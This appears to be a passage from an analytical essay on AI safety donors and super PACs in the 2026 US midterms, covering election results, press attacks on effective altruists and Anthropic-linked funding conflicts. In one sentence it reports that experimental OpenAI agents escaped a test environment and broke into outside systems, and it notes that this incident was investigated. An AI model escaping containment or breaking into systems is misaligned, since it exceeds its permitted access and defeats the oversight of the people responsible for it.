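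If each of the nine Republicans whom the populist groups attacked had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time, assuming that the races were independent. They weren't, because the same national swing affected all of them, and that makes nine losses even more likely. Republicans also lost regardless of which group funded them. Public First's Republicans lost, as did Leading the Future's in South Carolina and three Senate candidates whom the Alliance for a Better Future supported.

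The AI safety donors also chose their candidates, and donors can inflate their win rates by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

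Ricketts is a weak exception for a similar reason. Public First's Republican committee spent $262,625 to support him, while crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5 million, about fifty times as much, against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. If outside money saved Ricketts, very little of it came from AI safety donors.

Democratic campaigns had also taken up the subject on their own. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and estimated that they cost perhaps $60 million. It had found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and plainly wanted Democrats to conclude that this message works, but campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living,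 data centres or corruption in Washington. Catastrophic risk from AI, which most of the donors in this history care about, was a minor theme.

It is disputed whether AI decided votes. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because a lifelong Democrat may sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote Democratic as usual. The clearest results were on data centres, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures.

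The November results also test only a small part of the spending. By The Intercept's count, 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. A better test would compare candidates who got help in a primary with similar candidates who did not, and then track how the winners vote on AI bills, but Congress hasn't held those votes yet.

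### What it says about money for conservatives

Public First's losses are weak evidence that spending on Republicans is a waste, or that Good Ventures was right to stay away. De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer and Singer all became their party's nominees before losing in the Democratic wave, and money may have helped them get that far. In a better Republican year, some of them might now be in Congress.

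A lost House race is also almost no evidence of whether a grant to a conservative think tank in 2023 would have produced results by 2026. A super PAC pays for a few weeks of advertising before the candidate wins or loses, whereas a think tank builds trust over years and can keep working when its party loses an election.

Earlier in the year, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his Utah bill on AI transparency. He defended it in public for months and then won election to the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Encode's donation to his campaign was far smaller than Public First's spending. His victory suggests that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and still win, at least in Utah, but it doesn't show that outside money decided the race.

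Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump would have to sign the result. Hashim expected Republican support to be easier to win than before, because their election defeat would make Republicans more willing to oppose the president. He predicted that Congress would pass a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027. If he is right, safety advocates will have gained more from the national swing to the Democrats than from anything their donors paid for.

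Hashim did credit the donors with one effect. Members of Congress had feared that Leading the Future would spend heavily against anyone who supported regulation, and they would fear it less after its losses. Many of the new donors had wanted this. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving when he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence, and he gave to members of both parties.

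Donors like Eliosoff should be judged by whether candidates speak freely about AI rather than by how many win, and in 2026 a great many candidates did speak freely. Leading the Future also spent less than its opponents had expected, and Gage says it finished with more than $20 million unspent. Safety donors' money may have deterred it. It may equally have held back because voters had come to dislike AI companies so much that the companies' support hurt candidates, in which case candidates would have spoken freely without Eliosoff's help.

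### What the exposure cost

Donors and advocates did suffer for their visibility, mostly through bad press. On 29 October, five days before the election, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). The article alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI.

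Wang built the case around three events in July. On 21 July, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill in the House. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

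Wang then traced personal and financial ties. Page Hedley of Guidelight had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once took money from FTX. Hedley also advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Encode.

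These ties are real, and some are documented in federal filings or on the groups' own websites. Transformer's tracker lists Adler's donation as $10,000. But the ties show only that people who worry about AI know one another and share funders. They do not show that anyone planned the campaign before July. A security failure at OpenAI, which the company itself announced, set off the campaign. The letter also named the nonprofits that had helped with it, which makes a secret operation less likely.

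More awkwardly for advocates, Wang reports that Anthropic ranked first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign and second among contributors to Lieu's. Giving to the Republican who writes the bills is a sensible way for a company to start getting Republicans to listen on AI, but it also lets critics say the company paid for any bill that follows.

Criticism also came from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic* on 12 October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) used the Pentagon's attack on the movement as an occasion to attack it too. According to the article's subtitle, the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves". A donor who avoided Republicans to keep the left's goodwill would have gained little in this case.

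Politicians on the same side of the argument also objected. Guardrails was targeting candidates from both parties in competitive districts, as Curi reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026). Some Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI. Democrats won in a landslide, so their warning was not tested.

There is no sign so far that the attacks reduced giving. Curi noted in October that Trump's allies had begun a new line of attack on Anthropic and safety advocates, but still expected the advocates' political influence to grow. However, the Pentagon's slogan appeared only in September and the two articles in October. By the end of September, Public First's two candidate committees had already raised $29 million and spent almost all of it. Donors who gave in the spring could not have been reacting to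 these attacks, so their giving in 2027 will be better evidence of any effect.

The best-documented case of a donor retreating comes from the other side. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's own staff revolted. The gift would have added a third to what Leading the Future had received from its three main sources. Brockman had presumably expected hostile journalists, but he also had to work with the angry staff. Moskovitz's complaints in 2024 were similar, since he minded the arguments with effective altruists at least as much as the newspaper coverage. Exposure may deter donors most when the criticism comes from people they can't ignore.

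The attacks' effect on influence is harder to judge. House Republicans and Democrats were sponsoring AI bills before the *Stanford Review*'s coverage, and the election then strengthened the party that was friendlier to regulation. The administration already disliked effective altruists and now had new material to use against them, but it had attacked them in September without relying on reports about Page Hedley.

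### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money comes from people who build AI. Transformer's tracker lists the donors to Public First's lead super PAC, which passes money to the other two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and a colleague, Peter Lofgren, gave $999,900. Anthropic employees gave about 81 per cent of the money from named individuals. Most of the rest came from a donor at the University of California and another at Google DeepMind.

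Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna is on the tracker's lists of top donors to the network's three super PACs, so advocates in this part of the field have visibly stopped depending on Good Ventures. But the network has its own dominant donor in Anthropic, whose $40 million equals half of what Public First had raised by June. Super PAC money is also of no use to think tanks. Research nonprofits still need grants, and many still get them on the advice of Coefficient Giving. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate July's break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

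Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their employees can easily sell their shares. The projection depends on both listings and covers giving to every cause. If 1 per cent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy committed to the field in 2024. A group that lost favour with one foundation could then apply to dozens of newly rich engineers.

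Those engineers may not be independent of one another as donors. Suppose a nonprofit has four equal donors, each with a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year for unrelated reasons. It would lose all four at once in only one year in 10,000. If all four hold their wealth in the same company's shares, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a crash that stops their giving, it would lose them all about one year in ten. FTX's grantees faced this kind of sudden loss in 2022, when a donor's fortune vanished within days.

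Anthropic and its senior staff have a more serious conflict of interest than Moskovitz did, because they are paying for election campaigns over rules that would govern their own products. When Politico examined Open Philanthropy in 2023, critics objected that a donor with a stake in Anthropic was paying for policy advice in Congress. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes no exception for companies that ask for regulation, and counts Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors who gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, also warns Democrats against letting AI companies fund politics and safety initiatives.

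Anthropic employees can fairly argue that they may be acting against their own financial interest when they give to candidates who want a law requiring government approval of powerful models. Such a law would probably delay Anthropic's products and could lower the value of its shares. The argument is weaker for milder rules, because a large company can afford audits and safety plans that a small rival can't, and might gain an advantage.

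Advocates who take this money may also hesitate to criticise its source. A group that relied on Good Ventures had to guess what Moskovitz would dislike, but it could usually attack an AI company without offending him. A group that relies on Anthropic's employees has an obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic, even though watching the company is part of its job. Guardrails, by contrast, says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates may start refusing Public First's money too.
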